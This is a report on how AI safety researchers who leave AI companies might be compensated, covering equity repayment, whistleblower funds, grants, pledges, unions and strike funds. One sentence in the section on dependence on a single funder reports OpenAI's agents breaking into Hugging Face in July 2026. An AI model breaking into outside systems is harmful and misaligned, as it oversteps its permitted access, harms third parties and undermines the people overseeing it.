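Opportunists are a serious problem for schemes that repay unvested equity but hardly any for those that repay vested equity. If a company threatens $2 million of vested equity, someone who signs its agreement keeps it all, while someone who refuses gets back only half, so nobody profits by refusing. With unvested equity, a person who was leaving anyway would collect money they had never expected to have. The researcher in the earlier example who leaves at month 4, with $2.4 million unvested, would receive $1.2 million for four months' work. A fund could require a minimum period of service, cap the payment and spread it over several years of safety work, but the payment would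 then look much like an ordinary research grant.

Companies could also dismiss repaid leavers as paid critics. That charge would be fair if the money depended on what they said, but weaker if the fund published its terms and donors and paid people who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even if they never criticised anyone. Those who sign have a financial interest too, since they keep their equity by staying quiet. Rewards at a donor's discretion are harder to defend, because a leaver hoping for one has a reason to say what the donor wants to hear. Donors with shares in a rival company would create another conflict of interest, for example if wealthy Anthropic staff paid people to leave OpenAI.

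Finally, the money would go to people who are already well off. According to the matching proposal, this might sound like a waste, but people do respond to $500,000 or more that they had expected to earn. That may be true, but it justifies paying only those whose decisions the money would change, and a fund cannot easily identify them. A cap or a test of financial need would help, but leavers would have to disclose their savings.

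### What support exists in 2026

Existing funds mostly help whistleblowers with the costs of a dispute. AIWI compares three organisations, all of which also offer free legal advice:

| | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Other legal costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living costs during proceedings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security and mental health care | No | Yes | Yes |
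| Help with changing careers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lost equity | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

LASST specialises in AI safety cases and covers legal matters in the United States. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded it in 2024. According to AIWI's *LASST*, whistleblowers do not have to show financial need, but journalists and relatives who help them do. The fund prefers to pay expenses after people incur them, but can pay earlier if necessary.

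It is unclear whether LASST's fund is still open. The directory Civic Tech Field Guide marked it inactive in April 2026, while AIWI's comparison, last updated in November 2025, lists it as available.

Psst.org and The Signals Network work internationally and cover a wider range of needs. Psst.org can also match workers who have similar concerns so that they can disclose them together. Each organisation decides case by case and typically does not cover long-term living costs. A researcher who resigns without a legal dispute might get advice and some help finding new work, but is unlikely to receive years of income.

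American law offers some whistleblowers much larger sums. Programmes covering securities, commodities, tax and fraud against the government pay 10% to 30% of what the government recovers, according to AIWI. A $10 million recovery could bring an award of $1 million to $3 million, enough to cover a loss like the one Kokotajlo faced. But the award depends on the recovery, not on the whistleblower's loss. AIWI puts the average award under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, at about $140,000.

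These programmes also require a violation of the relevant law. Even an accurate warning that a company is building dangerous AI would not qualify on its own. People who signed OpenAI's old exit agreement had waived any such award.

The same gap affects protection against retaliation. Bullock and Arnold (2025) cite the open letter's argument that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. The policy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes staff who rely on patchy state laws or try to fit their concerns into securities law.

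Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter of support from 22 groups. But in June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no action beyond its referral to a committee the day it was introduced.

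Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urge Congress to widen the current proposals in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees notice.

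Laws against retaliation typically provide reinstatement, back pay or damages. These remedies could be worth a great deal to someone fired shortly before their shares vest, but they would probably do little for someone like Coxon, who resigned by choice.

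## Sampura Research and grants for former company researchers

Researchers who leave AI companies can raise a great deal of money for new work, though no fund is known to have replaced the shares they lost by leaving. Rishub Jain, who left Google DeepMind in May 2026, first asked a funder for a small grant to cover research expenses. He now runs a nonprofit, Sampura Research, which has about $11 million in funding.

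### From a small request to a new nonprofit

Jain spent about seven years at DeepMind. He worked on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and joined the safety team in 2023. There he studied scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems whose work is becoming too complex for them to follow. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that people and AI together spotted problems better than AI alone. The advantage was modest, which discouraged some of his colleagues, and Jain left the team.

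Jain continued the research in his own time with about 25 advisers and trainees, through a mentoring programme called SPAR. His funding request, *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm* (Rishub, 2026), describes a small budget. In autumn 2025 the project had $16,000 from SPAR and $2,000 of his own money, and 90% of that went on experiments with paid participants. SPAR gave another $20,000 for the spring, and Jain hoped donors would cover a further $30,000 of costs.

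Before he resigned, Jain considered becoming an independent researcher. He asked Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) for help with expenses. Jake Mendel, who works on its technical AI safety grants, said the staff encouraged Jain to come back with a more ambitious plan. Jain then founded Sampura with Joshua Jacob, who had also worked at Google.

News coverage put Sampura's funding at $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, and said that Coefficient Giving was paying for 18 months of work. Sampura reports $7 million for the first year and another $4 million pledged, all from Coefficient Giving. The two accounts would roughly agree if the pledged money is for the last six of the 18 months.

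Coefficient Giving now deliberately looks for founders. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a training placement with Mendel that includes pitching neglected projects to possible grantees. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advertised for a recruiter to headhunt founders. Few applicants could expect the response Jain got, though, because he had a long record at DeepMind and a project already under way. He was also considering independent work before anyone offered him millions, so the grant may have changed what he did after leaving more than whether he left.

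### What the money pays for

Sampura builds what it calls judges, which assess whether an AI system has behaved correctly and as intended. A judge can be a person, an AI system or a combination of the two. For the first six months, Sampura plans to improve these judges and rank them on a public leaderboard. It hopes AI companies will later use them to train and monitor their models.

This research is expensive because it requires computing power and many paid human participants. Sampura Research's *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, a job advertisement, lists a budget of roughly $1 million a quarter for computing and human data, about 50 times what SPAR gave Jain's project for the whole spring. At that rate, Sampura would spend about $4 million of the first year's $7 million on computing and data, leaving about $3 million for the salaries of a team of fewer than ten and all other expenses.

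Junior researchers at Sampura earn £100,000 to £150,000, and senior ones £150,000 to £200,000. "Staff" hires, who typically have deep expertise and have led research, earn £200,000 to £290,000, or about $273,000 to $395,000. The founders' pay is not public. The top salary falls within the range that Anthropic advertised for alignment research, but the Anthropic job also came with shares.

Sampura wants its work to help safety more than it helps companies make AI more capable, but it also wants its methods to work on tasks that measure capability. One reader of its announcement thought these aims conflicted, because a better judge of AI output is useful for both safety and capability, and questioned whether the work would favour safety at all. This is a fair concern about much safety research, even when a nonprofit does it.

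### Ways to fund work outside a company

A researcher leaving a company can apply for a personal grant, raise money for a new organisation, take a job at an existing nonprofit or join a fellowship.

Personal grants involve the least administration, but the recipient has no employer. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers study, unpaid internships and time to explore careers. One of its examples is a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants to spend six months looking into work on AI risk. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, also pays living costs during a career change, according to the grants directory Granted AI.

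The Long-Term Future Fund used to be a leading source of small grants. It had made more than 820 since 2017, averaging about $43,000 and totalling just under $35 million. In 2026 EA Funds, the organisation behind it, announced that it was closing the fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff. The new fund started with only about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of $150,000, and was trying to raise more. It is unclear how much money the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, still has for individuals, or how quickly it makes decisions.

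Starting an organisation can bring in much more, but the founders must also hire and manage people. Under Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, new organisations faced more checks and a higher bar than other applicants. The funder has since become much more eager to create them. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $160 million award to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

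The same announcement launched Project Tailwind, which aims to find and fund founders of ambitious safety projects. Coefficient Giving thinks many such people currently work at leading AI companies, so Tailwind is the closest thing to a 2026 scheme for people leaving those companies. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how much funding founders can get, for how long, or whether they can apply while still employed.

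Other organisations have grown in smaller steps. Timaeus began as a six-month research project with $143,000 from donors on Manifund, a website for funding projects. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, Timaeus received $455,000 from another funder a few months later, and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. It then announced it was merging into Resolution. This route suits people who are comfortable with short funding periods, at least for the first two years.

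AI companies have put money into the AI Safety Fund, which is run by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the total as more than $10 million, from contributors including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grantees that shared over $5 million. They included the California Institute of Technology and Apollo Research, so the fund looks better suited to established groups than to someone who has just resigned. A researcher who leaves and wants to criticise the companies might also prefer not to take their money.

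The main grant schemes compare as follows. The average for the AI Safety Fund is calculated from its latest round. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* gives the Schmidt Sciences terms, and UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* gives the terms for Coefficient Giving's capacity-building grants, which pay for things like training, events and career advice.

| Scheme | Typical size | Length | Decision time | Status in 2026 |
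|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, career grants | Depends on budget | Often 3 to 12 months | Aims for 6 weeks | Open |
| BlueDot Impact, career grants | Living and training costs | 6 to 12 months | Not stated | Open |
| Transformative AI Fund | Under $150,000 | Not stated | Not yet promised | Open |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity building | About $300,000 | Often several years | Not stated | Open |
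| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call | $50,000 to $5 million | 6 months to 2 years per project | 2 weeks, then about 2 months | Closed |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $5 million or more | 1 to 3 years | Not stated | Closed in May |
| AI Safety Fund | About $450,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Narrow projects only |
| Project Tailwind | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Open |

For a researcher who does not want to found anything, it is simpler to take a job at a nonprofit that has already raised the money and handles payroll and often visas. Several nonprofits are expanding quickly. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Hiring times vary by employer.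 In late August, Sampura was advertising for about two people to start in late September and two more in January 2027.

Fellowships such as those at MATS usually last a few months and provide a mentor and a stipend. They mostly suit people new to safety research. An experienced company researcher would more often be the mentor, as Jain was at SPAR, and would still need an income.

### The months between jobs

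A researcher who resigns before applying for a grant may have no income for some time. Under the 2025 technical safety call, applicants could expect a first reply within two weeks. They then had to write a full proposal and wait roughly two more months. These two waits came to about ten weeks, not counting the time spent writing the proposal. The funder also had to complete legal checks before it paid. Bridging grants are meant to cover this period.

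Besides losing their salary, researchers who leave a company in the United States may have to pay more for health insurance. Most people with company jobs there get insurance through their employer. They can usually keep the same coverage for a while after leaving, but must pay the full price themselves. Researchers in Britain have less to worry about because they can use the National Health Service.

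Visas can be a harder limit. Foreign staff on an American H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. A grant decision that takes ten weeks would come too late. One that takes six weeks would come in time, but a personal grant normally cannot replace a sponsoring employer. For these researchers, a job offer from a nonprofit that sponsors visas, as Sampura does in London, is more useful than a bridging grant. Coefficient Giving's description of its career grants does not mention visas or health insurance, although applicants write their own budgets and could presumably include the cost of insurance.

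Researchers who leave a company also lose access to its computers and unreleased models. Jain's request gives a rough idea of what it costs to continue a small project. He asked for $30,000 to cover the remaining two months of the programme and up to three months of finishing work. This included $15,000 for human experiments and $6,000 for running AI models.

Suppose a researcher needs $150,000 a year to live on, as in the earlier example, and spends six months between jobs. Living costs would come to $75,000, and research costs like Jain's would bring the total to $105,000. That total is within the Transformative AI Fund's usual limit and is less than a tenth of the $1.2 million in unvested equity that the hypothetical researcher loses by leaving at month 24.

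It is less obvious whether such a person should get a bridging grant, since they would also own $1.2 million in vested shares, though they might not be able to sell them yet. Coefficient Giving wants its career grants to go to people who could not otherwise find enough funding, and it may change a grant if the recipient gets other income. It does not specify how it treats savings, or shares an applicant cannot yet sell.

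### Getting an answer before resigning

The gap would largely disappear if people could get a grant while still employed, and some have. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she decided to move into AI safety. A career grant from Coefficient Giving let her quit and paid for a master's degree in machine learning. She later joined the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Her job at Microsoft was not frontier AI research, so she may have had less equity at stake than someone at OpenAI or Anthropic, but researchers there could also get a grant before quitting.

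Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also let people apply without being sure they would accept the money. Its example was an academic who might go into industry instead, but the same rule would have let a company researcher apply first and decide later. None of the funders above appears to require applicants to resign before applying, and none appears to guarantee a decision before a planned leaving date. It is not public whether Jain had his grant before he left DeepMind.

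Funders can decide very quickly when they are keen. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to help set up an institute for AI safety. He has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so his case is a poor guide to how long an unknown engineer would wait. Manifund's *Find funding fast* describes some AI safety funders as confirming grants in days and others as taking months.

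One cause of delay is a shortage of people to assess applications. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its work, even though most grants need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. When a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* asked why funders could not recruit from the many young people who want such jobs, someone replied that funders needed relatively senior AI safety specialists. Researchers leaving AI companies fit that description well, so funders who want to give them money faster may also be trying to hire them.

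### What grants replace

Grants can replace a salary, at least for a time. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries "to compete for top talent". It has not set a target, such as a percentage of company pay, and none of the other funders discussed here appears to have published a policy on matching company salaries. Sampura's pay suggests how high a salary Coefficient Giving will fund in practice. A staff researcher there could earn almost as much as the hypothetical researcher's $400,000 salary, but would get nothing to replace the $1.2 million in lost shares.

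Replacing those shares for a single recruit would take about a sixth of Sampura's first-year money. The same amount would cover three years' pay at the top of the salary range. Funders have not explained publicly why they pay salaries but don't replace lost equity, though the relative cost is probably reason enough.

EA Funds argues that the number of people who start organisations depends partly on how risky it is to try. For most people, it says, founding something means months of uncertain fundraising instead of a safe job, and reliable early money changes that choice. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. This is close to the argument for repaying lost equity, but early grants reduce the risk of ending up with no income, not the amount of pay that a leaver gives up.

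A grant can sometimes give researchers better access to computing than a company does. Google spends billions on AI, but Jain used some of his own money to run experiments while he worked there. He expects to have more resources for his project at Sampura, because researchers can't benefit from a large company's computers if the company doesn't want to support their project. Someone whose work depends on training the largest models or studying them before release would have better resources at a company.

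Grant funding is also less secure than a company job. A four-year share grant gives an employee some idea of their future pay, though the shares can lose value. Sampura's staff know of about 18 months of funding, after which they will need Coefficient Giving to renew it or another donor to take over.

### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, roughly 35 times the original size of the AI Safety Fund. If it turns down a $10 million proposal, the founders have few other funders to approach. Public alternatives include the Alignment Project, which is backed by the British government and other partners. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's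 total funding at £27 million. About a fifth of that would fund an organisation the size of Sampura for one year.

Coefficient Giving already funds many of the best-known nonprofits. It granted Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and its staff have now recommended a larger sum. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which matches one year of the $68 million renewal. A researcher who leaves a company to speak freely may still hesitate to criticise the organisation that pays for most of the field, or the other groups it supports. No evidence has emerged that Coefficient Giving punishes criticism, but people could be careful even if it never does.

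TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises another concern, that much of the money for outside scrutiny of AI companies may soon come from people who own shares in them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, for example, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating with two METR researchers. If AI companies' shares crashed, the budget for such investigations would shrink, perhaps just when the companies had the most reason to cut corners.

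Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defended philanthropy's role in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argued that governments are too slow to build AI safety expertise and have struggled to keep staff at their safety institutes, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Without donors, he said, organisations like Redwood would not exist. He also denied that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

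Berger explains convincingly why someone other than the companies should pay, but not why so much should depend on one organisation. New gifts from AI company staff could help if the donors choose different recipients and advisers. If they mostly give through Coefficient Giving, which is popular with Anthropic's executives, the field will have more money but few new independent funders.

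## Conditional pledges, unions and pooled funds

Grants help researchers one at a time, and each person who leaves still bears alone the loss of their shares. Some people who want to slow AI development have proposed that staff act together, so that each person's sacrifice achieves more.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong on 10 May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge, a promise that binds only once a stated number of others have made it. Researchers would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading company signed. The post leaves both numbers open and suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

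### How the pledge would work

Signers would not have to resign. They could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company rules, or keep coming to work but do only safety research. A signer who takes a month of approved holiday loses no pay, and their shares normally keep vesting. One who is absent without permission for three months could lose their job and all their unvested equity.

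The author wanted to begin with a survey asking staff whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what would stop them. If enough people were willing, someone would build a secure website. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company, such as 27 at one and 98 at another. Anyone who left their company would have to withdraw.

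Checking where people work is the hardest practical problem. The author sees no way to confirm a work email address without some risk that the employer will notice. The survey would probably also need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or research organisation as a partner. Some researchers lack the savings to go without pay, some could lose their visas along with their jobs, and staff at the Chinese companies might face scrutiny from their government.

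A commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. They also estimated that the less safety-minded companies were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. The author replied that companies were still generally thought to need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not matter for much longer.

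The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. There is no public sign that anyone has run the survey or started collecting pledges. The survey could have supplied some of the missing evidence about staff who stay.

Signing a petition is a much weaker test of commitment. In July 2026, OpenAI researchers were among those who signed one called "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing may carry some career risk, but the signer keeps earning a salary and vesting shares.

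### When signing is worth the risk

A researcher who walks out alone is certain to lose pay and barely slows any company down. With a threshold, a pledge takes effect only if enough people sign, so nobody loses pay by stopping alone. The threshold probably also reduces the risk of dismissal, because a company can replace five researchers more easily than 200.

The threshold does not remove the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others. Someone who wants a stoppage gets what they want if it goes ahead without them, and keeps their pay. For a person who thinks only about these costs and benefits, signing makes sense if:

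q × B > p × L

Here B is the most the researcher would give up to make the stoppage happen, and L is the pay they would expect to lose in it. p is the chance that enough people sign if this researcher does, and q is the chance that this one signature turns too few signatures into enough. The left side is the expected benefit of joining, and the right side the expected loss of pay.

Suppose a stoppage lasts three months and costs the researcher $30,000 a month in salary and $50,000 a month in vesting, or $240,000 in all. The researcher also sees a 20% chance of being dismissed and losing another $1.05 million in unvested equity, which adds $210,000 and brings L to $450,000. If the pledge has a 10% chance of taking effect, and this signature has a 1% chance of deciding whether it does, signing is worthwhile only if the researcher values the stoppage at more than $4.5 million. Few people would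 value it that highly, though Drake Thomas, who said he would give up all his Anthropic equity for a 1% better chance of survival, might if he thought the stoppage would help that much.

If K were one month and signers could use their holiday, L would be close to zero and almost anyone who favoured a stoppage could sign. But a month's holiday would slow the companies very little.

Requiring N signatures at every company protects people from stopping while their rivals carry on, but it makes success less likely. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only about 21% of the time. Without the two Chinese companies, the figure would be 33%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a frightening incident would bring in signatures at every company. Because the counts are anonymous, researchers also could not tell whether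 their own company was the one that needed more people.

The inequality also leaves out the risk of a leak. If the names leaked early, signers could suffer even if the stoppage never took place.

### Paying signers if the pledge fails

In an ordinary assurance contract, people promise money to a shared project and pay only if the promises reach a set total, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed making these contracts more attractive by having the organiser pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the total falls short.

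He called this a "dominant" assurance contract because, in the simplest case, signing is the best choice whatever other people do. Suppose a project goes ahead only if everyone asked contributes, and is worth more to each of them than their contribution. Someone who signs collects the bonus if anybody else refuses, and otherwise gains more from the project than they pay.

A bonus of F changes the researcher's calculation to:

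q × B + (1 − p) × F > p × L

With a 10% chance of success, a bonus of $50,000 would cover the whole expected loss of $45,000, even for someone who saw no benefit in the stoppage. If 200 people had to sign and only 199 did, the organiser would owe almost $10 million in bonuses. If the chance of success rose to 50%, the bonus would have to rise to $450,000 to cover the expected loss, so a bonus works best on people who expect the pledge to fail.

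Tabarrok designed his contract for contributions of money, which an organiser can collect. A version for AI researchers would attract people who signed for the bonus and did not intend to stop work. Signers could put down a deposit that they would lose if they broke the promise, but that would discourage the people with the least savings. Payments would also leave bank and tax records of who had signed.

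### A union for safety researchers

A separate proposal on LessWrong was for a union, or something like one, of staff who had joined AI companies because of the companies' safety promises. A company that breaks such a promise can ignore one researcher who threatens to quit, and that researcher's next threat will be less convincing. It would be harder to ignore the same threat from a large part of the research team.

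The proposal's author doubted that a union would work under American law. An employer must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over business strategy. The law does not protect supervisors who want to organise, which may exclude people who lead research teams. Since a 1938 Supreme Court decision, companies have been able to permanently replace staff who strike over pay or conditions. Strikers get priority when jobs come up later, but that would do little to reassure a researcher with $1.2 million in unvested equity.

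The author's alternative was an agreement to resign together if the company crossed certain red lines. A third party would keep the names secret and tell the employer only how many people had signed. Choosing the red lines would be difficult. Nobody would give up millions of dollars over a minor breach, but by the time a very serious one occurred, it might be too late for resignations to help. The company could also look for ways to comply with the wording while carrying on much as before.

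One reader concluded from the post that organising AI staff was less promising than they had thought, because so few would give up their unvested equity. The author replied that people do sometimes resign on principle, but lose their bargaining power when they do. Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer and policy writer, was more optimistic, and persuaded the author that a union might be possible after all.

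Another commenter listed clauses that a union contract could include, such as a ban on dismissal without just cause, more pay in cash instead of shares, and continued vesting during a strike. The commenter also pointed out that a team leader counts as a supervisor only if they have real authority, for example to hire or discipline people. Continued vesting would remove much of the cost of a strike for staff, but the company would have to agree to it first, so staff who went on strike to win that clause would not yet be protected by it.

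### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff have got furthest in organising, though mainly over military uses of AI rather than catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly reported that more than 600 Google employees opposed a deal letting the Pentagon use the company's models for classified work, but that Google went ahead. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for union recognition covering at least 1,000 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

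Only union members took part in that vote, and Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". On 19 May the company declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The staff ballot had not yet been held on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover 1,200 employees.

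One DeepMind employee told The National that if Google ignored their concerns, staff would discuss a "research strike" or stopping work on improvements to Gemini, the company's chatbot. British employers do not have to pay strikers. They can also generally withhold all pay from staff who come in every day but do only part of their work, provided the employer has made clear that it will not accept partial work.

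The union also wants a right of moral refusal, which would let staff turn down certain projects. Staff could presumably refuse work they thought dangerous while staying on full pay, with their shares still vesting. They would lose much less money than in a strike, but Google may not have to negotiate over this right. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* describes the bargaining as covering pay, hours and holidays, but not business strategy or corporate governance. It is unclear whether pay would include what happens to share grants during unpaid leave.

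Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who helped with the union drive, stopped work on her own in protest the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, using sick leave and holiday, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Paid leave protected her income, but it lasts only weeks, and one absent engineer has little effect on a company. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October over Google's military contracts. She later said the staff should have gone on strike together.

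Liguori also made public DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts. OpenAI's old exit papers contained a similar ban, but DeepMind's researchers accepted theirs when they joined. While the ban applies, DeepMind staff who publicly explain why they are striking may be breaking their contracts.

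High pay makes organising harder. According to the newsletter Obsolete, generous pay and benefits have largely kept unions out of big technology companies, and Steinhorn also cites stock options. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with 10% in other industries. Staff also have reason to fear dismissal, since Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

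DeepMind's researchers have some advantages in a dispute. They are hard to replace, and they can support themselves by selling vested Alphabet shares. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike, but she does not claim that the staff are close to striking.

### What a strike fund would cost

Unions often pay striking members, but usually much less than their normal wages. The cost of a fund for AI researchers would depend on what it promised to cover. In a hypothetical case, 200 people stop work for three months, each halfway through a four-year grant that vests at $50,000 a month.

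| What the fund covers | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Living costs of $12,500 a month | $7.5 million |
| Salary of $30,000 a month | $18 million |
| Salary and three months' vesting | $48 million |
| Salary and all unvested equity, if everyone is dismissed | $258 million |

Covering salaries adds up to $18 million, and replacing three months of vesting adds $30 million. The $30 million may be more than staff would lose. If a company only suspended vesting during the strike and extended each grant by three months, strikers who stayed afterwards would get all their shares, but late. Dismissal is the larger financial risk, and no realistic fund could insure everyone against it.

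Members would take a long time to save these sums. If 1,200 people on the same salary each paid 1% of it in dues, they would raise $4.3 million a year and need over four years to cover the salaries of 200 strikers. A fund that helped only people without savings could pay out far less. If 50 of the 200 strikers needed their living costs covered, three months of support would cost about $1.9 million.

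Large donors could afford even $48 million, but it would fund only a three-month stoppage. The same money would pay 250 research scientists at the top of FAR.AI's salary range for a year. A strike fund is good value only if a stoppage does more than delay some research, for instance by pushing governments to act. Donors would also have to choose a suitable legal body. An American charity would struggle to justify paying the salaries of well-off strikers, but unions can normally pay strike benefits, on which the strikers would usually owe income tax.

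### Pooling shares across companies

A pooled fund could also hold shares. Suppose 100 people at OpenAI and 100 at Anthropic each put in $500,000 of vested shares and received an equal stake in the $100 million pool. If OpenAI's share price then halved and Anthropic's stayed the same, each member's stake would be worth $375,000. Without the pool, the OpenAI members would have had $250,000 each and the Anthropic members $500,000.

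Members of the pool would gain less from their own employer's success and more from its rival's, which might weaken their financial reason to race. They would still own shares in AI companies, so an industry-wide slowdown could cost them as much as before. Leaving would not become much cheaper, because the pool would hold only vested shares.

Members would have to support leavers out of their future earnings. Suppose 200 people each vest $600,000 of shares a year and promise 10% of it to colleagues who leave for safety work. That would raise $12 million a year. If 20 people left and each lost $1.2 million, the money would replace half of their losses. But the plan would appeal most to people who already meant to leave. If 40 left, it would replace only a quarter, and the remaining members might stop contributing.

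Wealthy investors already have something similar to the first kind of pool, called an exchange fund. People who each own a lot of one company's stock swap it for a share of a mixed portfolio. American investors can usually postpone capital gains tax this way, but they typically have to stay in the fund for seven years to get the full benefit. That is too long for researchers who think the next three years are the most important for AI safety.

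### Contracts, tax and competition law

Share plans almost always forbid employees to transfer unvested equity, so a researcher could promise a pool only the proceeds from those shares if they vest. Employees usually need a private company's approval to transfer vested shares too, and OpenAI could refuse. Anthropic's lock-up blocks most transfers until spring 2027. Even after that, putting shares into a pool could count as a trade, which staff may not make while they know important facts that the public does not.

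Tax would reduce the money before it reached a leaver. Employees generally owe income tax when they receive shares from restricted stock units, even if they have promised to give some of them away. The leaver might also owe tax if the authorities treated the payment as income rather than a gift. Selling interests in a pool to colleagues would also be subject to securities law, which has rules on who may invest and what the organiser must disclose.

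A conditional pledge avoids most of these problems because no shares change hands, but it is hard to enforce. A court is unlikely to order a signer to stop working, or to award damages to the other signers, who would struggle to show that they had lost money. The pledge would depend on signers caring about their reputations, which is presumably why the LessWrong proposal includes publishing the names once the threshold is met.

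Strike law is poorly suited to a walkout across several companies. In Britain, unions have legal protection only for strikes that follow a ballot and concern a dispute between workers and their own employer, mainly over matters such as pay and conditions. This protection might well not cover a strike that began because enough people at other companies had signed a pledge, and that aimed to change government policy.

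Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they supply. A LessWrong commenter objected to the union proposal on similar grounds, arguing that workers should not fix the price of their labour, just as companies should not fix the prices of their products. American law exempts ordinary union activity by employees, but the exemption would be weaker if company managers helped to plan the stoppage, because the stoppage could look like an agreement between competitors to hold back their products.

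Staff would presumably keep their salaries and vesting if the companies themselves paused. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to arrange this when a model shows dangerous capabilities, including an agreement between developers and a legal duty to stop. An agreement would directly raise the competition problem, while a legal duty would largely avoid it, and researchers would not need a strike fund to take part.

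## Whether safety researchers should leave, or stay on different pay

Paying safety researchers to leave AI companies makes sense only if they do more good outside, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether they do. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, for Anthropic. In June 2026 Alex Turner left Google DeepMind with no job to go to. Both have explained their reasons at length, but only Carlsmith has said much about his own money.

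### Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind

Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind. In January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security had shot people dead, he began pressing Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He soon also tried to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, which he thought would permit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

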